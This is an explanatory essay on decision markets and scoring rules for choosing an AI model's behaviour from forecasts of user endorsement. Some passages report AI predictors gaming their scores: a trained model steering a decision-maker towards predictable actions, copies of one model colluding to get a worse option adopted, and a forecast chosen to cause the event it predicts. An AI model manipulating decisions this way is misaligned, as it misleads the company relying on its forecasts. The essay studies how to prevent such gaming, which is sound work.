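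In the first kind of randomisation, the organisation decides a small share of cases by coin flip and leaves the bets as they were. According to the critique, flipping a coin 5% of the time weakens the link between approval and prosperity by only 5%. This is correct and also applies to endorsement. Suppose the public is equally likely to be in a friendly or a hostile mood towards AI. B would have a 0.80 chance of a yes in a friendly mood and 0.40 in a hostile one, for an average of 0.60. Traders favour B 90% of the time when the mood is friendly and 10% of the time when it's hostile. A forecaster who doesn't know the mood would then give B a conditional forecast of 0.76. Flipping a coin in 5% of cases lowers it only to about 0.75.

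Dividing by *d*, which the critique doesn't cover, removes the rest of the bias. With these coin flips, the company takes B with probability 0.975 when B is ahead and 0.025 when it's behind. Dividing each payment by the relevant probability gives friendly and hostile moods equal weight again, so the best forecast is 0.60. The company still follows the higher forecast in almost every case.

The second kind counts bets only when the choice was random, as in Hanson's version with dice. The critique imagines two firms competing for a government contract. Officials choose at random 1% of the time, and otherwise follow the market about 80% of the time. If the worse firm bids up its own price, it has a 79% chance of winning the contract, but its bets count only when the random choice picks it, which happens 0.5% of the time. It could therefore risk almost 160 times the value of the contract and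 still expect a profit. An honest trader on the other side would have to tie up just as much money for a tiny chance of being paid.

This is a good argument against counting bets so rarely without making them larger. If the officials multiplied all gains and losses by 200, the manipulator's expected loss would be the same as if its bets always counted, and it could afford to risk only about 0.8 times the value of the contract. Honest traders would also earn their full expected profit from betting against it. But they would need large deposits, or shares like Wang and Pfeiffer's that they could pay for upfront, and they would have to tolerate being paid very rarely. Part of the objection therefore remains, because a rich manipulator can bear these risks more easily than most honest traders can.

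However, the critique's claim that no payout structure can reward honest causal forecasts that the company also acts on is too broad. The weighted draw does this when forecasters are risk-neutral and have no stake in the choice, and the company acts on their forecasts at least 95% of the time.

A firm that sells software for assistants that act unasked wants the company to choose B. The protection against manipulation by this firm depends on how bad B is. If B's true chance is 0.75, raising the forecast to 0.81 has an expected cost of 0.0036 units, and the expected reward for correcting it is equally small. If B's true chance is 0.30, raising the forecast to 0.81 costs about 0.26 units, roughly 70 times as much, and the reward for correcting it is equally large. The company can increase these amounts by raising the stakes, but the reserve it has to hold grows in proportion.

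## Getting honest advice without randomising

A company that uses the weighted draw must sometimes adopt the assistant it expects people to like less, and must keep money ready for payments many times the usual size. Several researchers have tried to get honest advice while always taking the option that looks best. With each method, they give up something, such as forecasts for the rejected options or the freedom to consult anyone with relevant knowledge.

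### Paying one adviser

The simplest substitute for a market is one well-informed adviser. She forecasts each option's chance of endorsement, and the company takes the option with the higher forecast. The company can't pay her by the ordinary quadratic score, because that score rewards predictability. If she honestly forecasts 0.80 for A and the company adopts it, her expected score is 0.84. An honest forecast for an option with only a 0.05 chance would give her an expected score of 0.9525 if adopted, because she can be nearly certain that the panel will reject it. She would therefore do best to understate A's chance of endorsement so that the company adopts the option the panel will almost certainly reject.

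Othman and Sandholm's payments for a single adviser avoid this. If she states *p* for the option the company takes, she receives 1 − (1 − *p*)² after a yes and pays *p*² after a no. When she believes that the chance of a yes is *q*, she expects

*q*[1 − (1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

An honest forecast is therefore worth *q*², which is 0.64 for A and 0.5625 for B. She wants the company to take A and wants to state A's chance correctly. She has no particular reason to forecast B accurately, as long as her forecast stays below 0.80.

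A market scoring rule based on the quadratic score would make these same payments to someone who found every forecast at zero and traded last. So a deterministic rule selects the best option when one informed person sets all the forecasts from zero. The original example, whose forecasts opened at 0.80 and 0.20, shows that this isn't true of decision markets in general.

Opening every forecast at the same level doesn't help unless that level is zero. If both opened at 0.50, an informed last trader could expect to earn 0.09 by correcting A to 0.80. She could expect 0.16 by correcting an option with a 0.10 chance of endorsement, though she would also have to push A's forecast below 0.10 to get that option chosen. Opening at zero protects only the first trade. If the first trader knows a lot about A but little about B, she may leave the forecasts at 0.80 and 0.20, and the next trader then faces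 the same situation as in the original example.

### Selling the adviser a stake

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out what a company can pay a single adviser to reveal if it always follows her recommendation. The company can give her a strict incentive to be honest about which option she thinks is best and about that option's expected value to the company, but not about any other feature of its outcome. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would tempt her to recommend options whose results are easy to predict.

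This doesn't matter when the verdict is yes or no, because the chance of a yes is then all there is to know. It becomes a problem if the company cares about the size of the majority. Suppose one option is certain to win 60% of the panel, and another is equally likely to win 90% or 40%. The second has the higher average, 65%. An adviser paid for predicting the exact share would recommend the first, because she can predict it perfectly. An adviser paid only for the average would recommend the second and state 65%, but would have no reason to mention the 50% chance of losing the majority.

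Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment rule that works amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the outcome. For a yes-or-no verdict, each share pays 1 after a yes and nothing after a no. Othman and Sandholm's payments are equivalent to selling her shares at a price that starts at zero and is always half the number she already holds. If she thinks A has a 0.80 chance of a yes, she buys until the price reaches 0.80, which gives her 1.6 shares for a total of 0.64. She then gains 0.96 after a yes and loses 0.64 after a no. Owning shares makes her want the best option to be chosen, and the number she buys reveals her forecast. Simply giving her shares would also lead her to recommend the best option, but it wouldn't reveal her forecast.

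The sums are much smaller than under the weighted draw, but the adviser expects to earn 0.64 even if she only confirms that A is better, which the company's opening forecasts already implied. Ten such advisers would expect 6.4 between them for saying the same thing, whereas a market pays nothing to a trader who agrees with the current forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when the company consults several experts and any of them might know anything, it can't pay them according to how much they change its mind. They suggest setting each expert's stake in advance, according to how much the company would pay to learn what she knows.

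Shares can also deal with the company's private information. In the trial example, the adviser can recommend B if the company learns of a good result, and A if it learns of a bad result or learns nothing. She holds separate shares for each case, which pay only if that case occurs. The company's overall chance of a yes is then 0.675, the best it can achieve without waiting for the trial. But the company has to list in advance what it might learn, and later report honestly what it did learn.

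The bigger difficulty is that the adviser gains whenever the panel says yes, whatever the cause. If she could influence the users of B so that its chance rose from 0.75 to 0.85, B would be worth 0.7225 to her and she would recommend it over A. Her forecast would be accurate and the company would get the verdict it had asked for. Owners who care about their firm's value benefit when their adviser also wants that value to rise. But a yes verdict is only evidence that people have good reason to endorse a behaviour, and someone can bring about a yes even when people have no such reason.

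The company also cannot balance such an adviser with someone who gains if the verdict is no. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when any expert's information might change the choice, no expert may profit from failure, because she would then want the company to choose badly. They compare this to a ban on short-selling, or betting that a share will fall. In an ordinary decision market, a trader who had lowered B's forecast would have a reason to publicise B's faults during the six months before the verdict. Under a share scheme, nobody the company pays would have that reason. The company should therefore keep its adviser away from the panel and from the material the panel reads, which is harder if the adviser is an AI system that the panel also uses.

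### Setting two predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) makes the payments add up to zero so that no one has a stake in a yes verdict. It is designed for AI systems that predict the consequences of actions while people choose among them. Two predictors each forecast every option. After the verdict, each receives her own score minus the other's, or minus the average of the others' if there are more than two. The company uses an optimistic version of the max rule, which takes the higher of the two forecasts for each option and picks the option for which that forecast is highest.

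Suppose both predictors know that the true chances are 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B. If both are honest, the company takes A and neither gains. If one raises her forecast for B to just above 0.80, the company takes B and she expects to lose 0.0025 to her honest rival. If both state 0.70 for A, the company takes B, but either can do better by stating 0.80, because the optimistic rule would then select A and she would expect to win 0.01.

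Hudson proves that this holds generally when both predictors know the truth. In every equilibrium, meaning every pair of reports that neither predictor can profit from changing alone, the company takes the best option and both predictors state its true chance. Their forecasts for B can be slightly wrong, but a large error would let the other predictor profit. If one predictor stated 0.20 for B, the other could raise her own forecast to just above 0.80, get B adopted and expect to win 0.30. In this example, both forecasts for B must lie between 0.70 and 0.80 in equilibrium.

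The same calculation shows what goes wrong if the predictors know different things. Suppose one of them honestly believes that B's chance is 0.20. The other, who is better informed, can again raise B to just above 0.80 and expect to win 0.30, the same reward as under the max rule in an ordinary market, and the company again adopts the worse assistant. The optimistic rule at least stops her from getting B chosen by understating A's chance, since the company would use her rival's 0.80 for A. Hudson also proves the result for two predictors when the company averages their forecasts, but averaging would make that lie work again. By stating 0 for A and 0.75 for B, she could bring the averages to 0.40 and 0.475 and expect to win the full 0.3025.

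Hudson lists this assumption about shared knowledge as the main theoretical gap and considers it less worrying when one AI model makes both predictions. That seems right, but the company then gets only one model's opinion, whereas a market could combine what many people know. Using one model also creates a risk of collusion. Two copies can't both raise their scores at each other's expense, but they might share some other incentive to get B adopted. If B's true chance were 0.30 and both copies stated 0.81, neither would lose anything. A copy that stated 0.30 would gain about 0.26 on average, but copies that reason alike may all pass up that gain. An AI developer choosing how its next assistant should behave might well use that assistant's predecessor to make the predictions, and the predecessor may have been trained to favour some behaviours.

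A uniqueness result shows that any scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike and still leads to the best option under these conditions must be zero-sum. The result does not apply to shares, which favour a yes over a no. A company choosing by endorsement already knows that it prefers a yes, so it can easily specify that preference. The benefit of treating outcomes alike is that two predictors who both state 0.80 have no reason to influence the panel, because neither gains from its answer.

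Zero-sum scoring doesn't correct for the company's private information, though. If both predictors expect the company to drop B after a bad trial, they can still ignore the possibility of a bad trial and state 0.67, even though the causal forecast is 0.55.

Another of Hudson's decision rules shows how fragile the results can be without shared knowledge. If the predictors disagree about any option, the company takes one they disagree about. Otherwise it takes the best option. In theory, this gives both predictors a strict incentive to be honest about every option, so they never disagree. But if either forecast were even slightly wrong, the company would choose more or less at random.

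If the company is willing to randomise a little, zero-sum scoring is less restrictive than Chen and colleagues' weighted draw, which must give every option some chance. Hudson shows that, under some conditions on the decision rule, the company can leave dangerous options out of the draw entirely and still get honest forecasts for every option left in it.

Hudson tested zero-sum training on a small artificial problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose among the actions. During training, the predicting model adjusted its forecasts to improve its score, including by changing which action the decision-maker chose.

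Without any intervention, the model learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Its forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker's results kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. The most effective version generated two slightly different predictions by randomly switching off parts of the model, and it reduced manipulation faster than removing the model's opportunity to influence choices did. The findings barely changed with the quadratic score, with averaged forecasts or with more than two predictors.

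This is encouraging, but the decision-maker in these experiments chose actions at random, favouring those that looked better. The experiments therefore give little direct evidence about a company that always takes the top option. They also give little evidence about predictors who know very different things, because both predictions came from one model.

### Forecasting something the company will see anyway

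*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the problem of unjudged options by paying forecasters to predict a proxy, a signal that the decision-maker will see whichever option it takes. In the main version, the decision-maker already holds a private signal about one option. Forecasters predict what that signal would be for every option, and a market scoring rule pays them once the decision-maker reveals it. The decision-maker then converts the forecasts into chances of success and takes the best option. Since the payments don't depend on the choice, forecasters gain nothing by influencing it.

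For the assistants, the proxy could be the result of a two-week trial. Suppose the trial goes well with probability 2/3 if the panel would eventually say yes, and with probability 1/3 if it would say no. If a forecaster believes that the chance of a yes is *q*, her honest forecast for the trial is

*q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/3 = 1/3 + *q*/3,

which is 0.60 for A and about 0.583 for B. The company reverses the calculation to get 0.80 and 0.75. It also avoids the bias from private information, because it pays on the trial result whatever it later decides, so a forecaster can't ignore the cases in which B would be dropped.

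The company shouldn't read a forecast of the proxy as a forecast of success. Wang and Pfeiffer use the same 2/3 and 1/3 in an example where someone with a favourable signal about an option raises her forecast that it will succeed from 0.50 to 0.67. The chance that the proxy, the decision-maker's own signal, is favourable is then only 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.56.

Forecasters also earn little for good information when the proxy is weak. The forecaster who knows that B's chance is 0.75, not 0.20, can raise the trial forecast from 0.40 to 0.583. She expects to earn about 0.034 for this, a ninth of the 0.3025 she would expect for the same correction if the panel judged B. The company could offset this by multiplying all payments by nine.

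The company might not need to test both assistants either. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the decision-maker's signal concerns only one of two options, and a forecaster who has changed only the other forecast earns nothing. The company could test just one assistant, chosen at random, provided that forecasters don't know which. A promise to follow the random draw would be much easier to keep if the draw affected only which assistant the company tests, not which it adopts.

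The simulations used three artificial forecasters that learned by trial and error. After about 5 million rounds, the decision-maker chose as well as a statistical model given all the forecasters' signals. The signals were simple and followed fixed probabilities, and the researchers haven't tried the method on people.

For endorsement, the method depends on the link between the proxy and the verdict. It assumes that what forecasters know and what the trial shows are related only through the option's true quality. Suppose forecasters also know that novelty will make B's trial five percentage points more likely to go well. They will honestly forecast 0.633, and the company will translate this into a 0.90 chance of endorsement and adopt B. A forecaster who knows that B's users stop checking its work after four months can't earn anything from that knowledge, because a two-week trial won't show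 it. To estimate the link between proxy and verdict, the company needs past options with both a trial and a verdict, but it has verdicts only on those it adopted.

Wang and Pfeiffer offer two variants for a decision-maker without a signal of its own. The decision-maker can give one adviser a share of its profits in return for her signal, though an adviser on endorsement would then want the verdict to be yes. Or it can ask two people for their signals and pay them when they agree, with a correction based on earlier tasks so that they can't earn money by always giving the same answer. In both variants, the people giving signals must not collude with the forecasters or with each other. Paying for agreement seems particularly risky here, because two people may share a first impression that neither would still hold after six months.

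### Asking everyone at once

Forecasters in a market see each other's forecasts, so the last to report knows which option she can get adopted. If they all report at once, nobody knows this. York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021) use this idea in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* to help lenders in poor communities find reliable borrowers. Neighbours privately state how likely each applicant is to repay, and the lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if that applicant gets a loan.

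Their first method suits a lender with enough money to lend to everyone who meets a minimum standard. It sets each neighbour's expected score to zero at the point where her report is just high enough for the lender to make the loan. A neighbour who thinks an applicant is worse than that would expect to lose money by overrating him. An AI company could use the same method for features that don't compete with each other, adopting each one whose combined forecast is above, say, 0.60.

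If the lender can make only one loan, the method fails. York and colleagues give an example with three neighbours, two applicants and a lender who averages the reports:

| | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 | Neighbour 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Applicant 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

If everyone is honest, Applicant 1 gets the loan and Neighbour 2 expects about 0.07. If she instead states 0 for Applicant 1, Applicant 2 gets the loan and she expects 0.17. She again gains by talking a rival down, and A and B would have the same problem.

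The second method removes this temptation with a fee. Each neighbour receives a fixed amount if the chosen applicant repays, but pays a fee equal to any loss her report causes the others, measured by their own stated forecasts. (Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, or VCG, mechanism.) Suppose the amount is 1/3 each and there is no minimum standard. If Neighbour 2 is honest, Applicant 1 gets the loan, as he would have without her report, so she pays no fee and expects 0.40 ÷ 3, or about 0.133. If she gets Applicant 2 chosen, she expects 0.283 from his repayment but owes a fee of 0.167, because the others forecast that he is less likely to repay. That leaves her about 0.117, which is less than she expects from being honest.

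The neighbours' uncertainty about one another's reports replaces the random draw that Chen and colleagues used. If any combination of reports from the others is possible, any false statement about how applicants compare might lead the lender to choose the wrong one, so honest comparisons are strictly best. But a neighbour could still add the same amount to all her forecasts without affecting anything. A minimum standard prevents this, as long as no neighbour's opinion counts for too much. With a standard of 0.80, each must have less than a fifth of the total weight, so the lender needs at least six neighbours.

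When York and colleagues published, they were running an initial deployment with 100 agricultural borrowers in Uganda. The method suits lending because repayment is what the lender wants. For endorsement, it has the same weakness as selling shares, because every participant is paid only after a yes.

It also assumes that people don't change their opinions when they hear what others think. The proof values each neighbour's payment at her own stated belief, even after she learns what the others said. This assumption fails for a forecaster who would change her mind about B on hearing that five well-informed people disliked it. Markets, by contrast, let people learn from each other's forecasts before making their own.

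### Advisers who must live with the choice

So far, we have assumed that the advisers care only about their payments. The people who know most about living with an assistant probably also care which one the company chooses, since many of them will have to use it. Even a small personal stake can outweigh the payments. Under the single-adviser rule, an honest adviser expects 0.0775 more from A than from B, so if B were worth 0.20 to her personally, she would recommend B.

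Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* shows how to correct for this if the company knows her stake. The company subtracts from her payment whatever she personally gains from the option it chooses. In the example, she loses 0.20 if the company adopts B, which exactly cancels her benefit, so A is again worth more to her. The company has to promise to make the right deduction for whichever option it chooses, but it needn't announce its decision rule in advance. Keeping the rule secret without making the deduction would make lying less attractive, but wouldn't remove the incentive.

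She also has to agree to take part. If B were worth a full unit to her and she expected the company to adopt it without her advice, she would prefer to say nothing, because honest advice would lead the company to adopt A, which would earn her only 0.64. The company would have to offer her at least another 0.36.

Companies will rarely know a stake exactly, so Boutilier also works out how much an error in estimating it can distort the forecast. If the company knows each of her possible gains to within an amount δ and estimates them all in the same way (always using the midpoint, for example), she can't gain more than δ by lying. Under a quadratic score where a perfect forecast is worth *U*, misstating a probability by *x* costs her *Ux*², so she will misstate it by at most √(δ/*U*).

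If the company knows her gains to within $1,000, it needs a scoring unit of $100,000 to keep her error below ten percentage points. To keep her error below five points, which is the difference between A and B, the company needs a unit of $400,000. These are worst cases, and Boutilier shows that the company can save money by making the penalties steep only near the point where its decision would change.

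His model has one adviser and assumes that the quantity she forecasts will be observed whatever the company decides. So it doesn't solve the problem of unjudged options, though the company can add his deduction to a method that does. When there are several advisers, he finds no way to avoid a subsidy that grows with their number.

For endorsement, the deduction is close to circular, because to pay a user correctly the company would have to know what she would gain from living with B, which is much of what it is trying to find out. It would also have to pay people less for advice whenever the option they recommended was good for them. Boutilier recommends choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the decision-maker's. The company should probably do this by hiring outsiders to make the forecasts and asking users only about their own experience.

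### Choosing a method

To choose between the two assistants, the company should probably first ask whether a short trial predicts the panel's verdict well enough. If it does, proxy forecasts are the most attractive substitute, because they cover both assistants and give nobody a stake in the choice. If it doesn't, the company should ask whether one adviser knows nearly everything relevant and can be kept away from the panel. When knowledge is scattered among people who would learn from one another, none of the substitutes replaces a market with a weighted draw.

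| What the company has | Method | What it learns | Main weakness for endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-informed adviser | Selling her shares in a yes verdict | The best option and its chance of a yes | She gains from any yes, including one she helps to produce |
| Two predictors with the same knowledge | Zero-sum scoring | The best option and its chance of a yes | It fails if one knows more, or if both want the same option adopted |
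| An early signal closely linked to the verdict | Proxy forecasts | Forecasts for every option, by way of the signal | Knowledge about slow effects earns nothing |
| Several advisers who will keep their own opinions | Simultaneous reports with a VCG fee | The option with the highest average forecast | All of them gain from a yes, and none can learn from the others |
| An adviser whose stake it knows | Boutilier's deduction, added to another method | The same as with the other method | Knowing a user's stake means already knowing much of the answer |
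| Scattered knowledge, a large reserve and no intolerable options | A market with a weighted draw | Forecasts for every option | It must sometimes adopt the worse option |

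## Training and checking a language model on the verdicts that arrive

So far, most of the forecasters have been paid people. An AI company may prefer to use a language model, which can forecast every option for every kind of user within minutes and needs no deposit. Training replaces payment by adjusting the model towards forecasts that score well. As with people, honesty depends on which forecasts are scored and on whether the forecasts themselves can affect which ones are scored.

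Training also needs far more verdicts than one company-wide choice can supply. Suppose the company sets its assistant's behaviour separately for each of 10,000 client organisations. For each client, the model forecasts separate probabilities that a panel of the client's staff would endorse A and that it would endorse B. The company then adopts one of the two for that client, and the panel gives one verdict six months later.

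### Fitting old verdicts or rewarding live scores

The company could train the model on past decisions, adjusting it to make its forecasts for the adopted options fit their verdicts as closely as possible. Since those choices are already fixed, the model can improve its score only by forecasting the verdicts better. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that the best-fitting forecast is then the true chance of a yes, as long as nothing hidden influenced both the choice and the verdict.

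This holds only for options that the company sometimes adopted. If every past client got A, the score doesn't depend on the forecast for B, so a model that gives B 0.20 fits the record as well as one that gives it 0.75. A language model will still produce a forecast for B, based on what it has learned about A and about people in general. That forecast may be good, but the company has no verdicts on B to check it against.

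Alternatively, the company could act on the model's forecasts and reward the model for its score on each verdict that follows. The model can then also raise its score by steering the company towards an option whose verdict is easy to predict, just as the single adviser paid by the ordinary quadratic score can. This can happen without any planning by the model, because training that tries small variations and reinforces whichever score best can produce a false forecast that steers the choice.

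Dividing each score by the probability of the choice removes this incentive for a model as it does for a person. Boeken and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't need the probabilities. In the quadratic score, only the term (*p* − *q*)² measures how far the forecast *p* is from the true chance *q*. When one option gets several verdicts under the same forecast, the company can estimate that term alone. With *n* verdicts, of which a share *s* are yes, the estimate is

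(*p* − *s*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1).

For a forecast of 0.80 and 15 yes verdicts from 20 similar clients, this gives 0.0025 − 0.0099 = −0.0074. A single estimate can be negative, but the estimates are right on average. An honest model's expected penalty is now zero whichever option the company takes, so the model gains nothing from steering the company towards predictable options. It still faces no penalty for a wrong forecast about an option the company never takes.

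A company would probably retrain in rounds, with each new model learning from the choices its predecessor guided. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a related problem, in which a forecast influences the event it predicts. Refitting to each round's outcomes leads to forecasts that are accurate, or nearly so, once people have reacted to them. Maximising the score while taking the forecast's influence into account generally doesn't lead to accurate forecasts, and errors of more than 5–10% were common in the paper's simulations.

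In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. Under the assumed formula, publishing a forecast of 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 would make the probability of a run equal to the forecast. An accurate forecast of 0.10 scores 0.91 on average under the quadratic score. But a forecast of 1 would cause a run with probability 0.946 and score 0.946 on average, so the highest-scoring forecast is one that would probably cause a run. A panel that read the model's forecast before judging might react similarly, so the company should keep forecasts from panels until they have given their verdicts.

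Refitting in rounds can also reintroduce steering through the company's decisions about the model. If the company runs ten versions live and keeps the one with the best score, it may keep one that steered clients towards predictable options. Comparing all ten on the same logged choices would be safer. Even then, the company can't be certain how a model will behave once its forecasts affect clients' choices. In the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson doubts that training only on data where predictions have no effect can produce incentives that generalise as intended.

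### Learning from the chosen option only

Computer scientists call this kind of task a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks one of several machines and sees only what that machine pays. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner also gets some information before each pick, as the company does about each client. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) gives the example of internet advertising, where a website learns whether a user clicked on the advertisement it displayed but not whether she would have clicked on another.

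A learner that always picks the machine with the best record can get stuck. If the model starts with 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, the company adopts A everywhere, A's verdicts confirm the 0.80, and the model gets no evidence that would raise B's forecast to 0.75. More data doesn't help unless some of it is about B. The usual remedy is to occasionally pick an option that doesn't look best, which the weighted draw already does.

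Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated forecasters that learn in this way from a decision market. Each round had two urns, each of either the red type, with two thirds red balls, or the blue type, with one third. The decision-maker wanted to pick a red-type urn. The forecasters drew balls and took turns updating a public forecast for each urn. The decision-maker then picked the urn with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. Each forecaster received the change it had made in the picked urn's logarithmic score, divided by the probability of picking that urn.

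The forecasters were very simple. Each computed its new forecast as a weighted sum of the previous forecast and the balls it had seen, on the scale ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. On that scale, a correct forecaster adds ln 2, or about 0.69, for a red ball from the urn it is forecasting, subtracts 0.69 for a blue one, and ignores balls from the other urn. The weights started at random, and training adjusted them to raise the score.

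Wang and Pfeiffer ran this with 3, 5, 9 and 15 balls, each seen by a different forecaster, and compared it with a single forecaster that saw all of them. Both arrangements learned forecasts close to the correct ones, and the decision-maker did about equally well with either. As the number of balls grew, the single forecaster needed more rounds to bring its squared error below 0.005, but the separate forecasters didn't. The decision-maker still picked red urns less often than an ideal observer would, because it picked the urn with the lower forecast 10% of the time.

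When trained under the max rule, a lone forecaster that saw one ball usually learned to be accurate, even though lying would have earned a higher reward. In some runs it learned to understate its forecast for one urn after drawing a red ball from the other. It never learned to do this after a blue ball. A blue ball makes its urn less likely to be picked, so the forecaster would have had to lower the other urn's forecast a long way to change the pick. Training adjusted the forecasts in small steps, so it didn't find a lie that raised the reward only when it was large.

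With three forecasters under the max rule, the one that went first learned to exaggerate the chances of both urns. The other two corrected the exaggeration, so the final forecasts were accurate and the decisions were about as good as under the randomised rule. However, the first forecaster earned far more than the others.

These results are encouraging for weighted scores but only mildly encouraging for the max rule. The forecasters had six weights for each urn and no representation of how the game worked. A language model can read a description of the scoring rule and reason about it, so it could find a large lie without first trying the small, unprofitable ones.

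### Checking the forecasts against a log

A company that randomises can check its model without relying on the model's incentives. It needs a complete log:

1. Before each draw, the company records what it knows about the client, the forecast for each option and the probability of each option.
2. It records which option the client got, noting any case in which a manager overrode the draw.
3. When the verdicts arrive, it estimates how often clients would endorse each option if every client got it.
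4. It compares forecasts with verdicts, separately for options that it preferred and options that chance picked.

Suppose the model prefers A for every client, so each of the 10,000 clients gets B with probability 0.05 and about 500 verdicts on B arrive. If B's true chance of a yes is 0.75, the share of yes verdicts has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or about 0.02. The difference between A and B is 0.05, so the company could barely detect it. If the company split the clients into ten types, it would have only about 50 verdicts on B for each type and a standard error of about 0.06, which is too large for it to tell A from B.

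In a real log the probabilities will differ between clients, so a plain average of B's verdicts would overrepresent the clients who were more likely to get B. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. The company adds up 1/*d* for every client that got B and said yes, where *d* is that client's probability of getting B, and divides the total by 10,000. With 375 yes verdicts at a probability of 0.05, the estimate is 375 × 20/10,000 = 0.75.

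This estimate is right on average, but its standard error is about 0.038, twice that of the plain share, because it also varies with how many clients get B. The doubly robust estimator reduces the standard error by starting from the model's forecasts. The company averages the forecast for B over all 10,000 clients. It then adds a correction, which is the sum of (verdict − forecast)/*d* over the clients that got B, divided by 10,000.

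According to *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, the result is unbiased if either the probabilities or the forecasts are accurate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), a longer treatment, also analyses the case where both are somewhat wrong. The table shows both kinds of error for B, whose true chance is 0.75.

| Estimate of B's endorsement | The log gives the right probability, 0.05 | The log gives 0.05, but the real probability was 0.06 |
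|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast alone, if it is 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.75 (standard error 0.038) | 0.90 |
| Doubly robust, with a forecast of 0.20 | 0.75 (standard error 0.031) | 0.86 |
| Doubly robust, with a forecast of 0.75 | 0.75 (standard error 0.019) | 0.75 |

The company sets the probabilities itself, so it should know them exactly unless managers quietly override some draws. For the company, the main benefit of the doubly robust estimator is therefore lower noise. The estimator's forecasts should come from a model that hasn't trained on the same verdicts. Otherwise the model may have memorised them, which would make the correction look smaller than it should.

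These standard errors also treat the verdicts as independent. A scandal about AI assistants could turn hundreds of panels against B in the same month, and adding more clients in that month wouldn't average out the effect. We also couldn't use this log to detect effects that appear only when nearly every assistant behaves the same way.

### Why the preferred option disappoints

Forecasts are calibrated if options get a yes as often as predicted, so that about 80% of those given a forecast of 0.80 get one. A company that checks calibration only on the options it preferred will often find that fewer of them get a yes than forecast, even when the model reports its actual estimates and its errors average out to zero across all options.

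Suppose A and B each have a 0.75 chance of a yes, and the model's forecasts for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The company adopts the option with the higher forecast, which is more likely to be the one the model overrated. On average, the higher of the two errors is 0.10/√π, or about 0.056. The adopted option therefore has an average forecast of about 0.81 but gets a yes 75% of the time. With ten options that have the same chance of a yes, the adopted option's forecast is too high by an average of 0.154.

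A model that allowed for the noise in its evidence would have kept both forecasts close to 0.75 and avoided the overshoot. The overshoot is therefore a sign that the forecasts are too spread out, and the company can correct this by pulling them towards the average. If all the forecasts are equally noisy, the correction won't change which option leads. But the model will usually know less about a new behaviour. If its errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 for A and 0.15 for B, B will have the higher forecast 37% of the time even if it is really five points worse. Pulling B's forecasts further towards the average than A's would make this mistake less common.

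To tell the overshoot from other errors, the company needs some choices that didn't depend on the forecasts. Suppose it tosses a coin for 1,000 of the 10,000 clients and picks the option with the higher forecast for the rest. About 500 clients then get the option with the lower forecast, as before. The coin-toss cases include overrated and underrated options equally often, so noise alone shouldn't make their average forecast too high or too low.

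| What the company finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Preferred options do worse than forecast, but coin-toss cases match their forecasts on average | Forecasts that are too spread out |
| Preferred and coin-toss options both do worse than forecast | General optimism |
| Preferred options match their forecasts, but options with the lower forecast do better than theirs | A model that understates the rival |
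| B does better where managers chose it than where the coin did | Managers who know something the model doesn't |

Understating a rival option, which was undetectable under the max rule, could now be detected. With 500 verdicts on options the model ranked lower, an average understatement of six points would be about three standard errors. The bias of about 12 points from the private trial in the earlier example would be even easier to detect.

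### What language models can forecast so far

Language models now seem to forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and the leading one outranked them for the first time on questions from prediction platforms. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, in September, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Figures in *AI forecasting in 2026* show that professionals were still well ahead of bots in the second quarter of 2025.

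The claim of parity has critics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute acknowledges the same weakness and plans a new human round. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that forecasters are given the current market price on market questions. After Dominus allowed for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by August clearly beat that price. Trading results are also mixed. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites a trial in which six leading models traded with real money and most made losses, which ranged from 16% to 31% on the exchange Kalshi.

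Dominus's objection matters most for endorsement. A question about a new assistant has no market price to start from. The benchmark's other questions come from long series of economic and similar data, but a new behaviour has no such history either.

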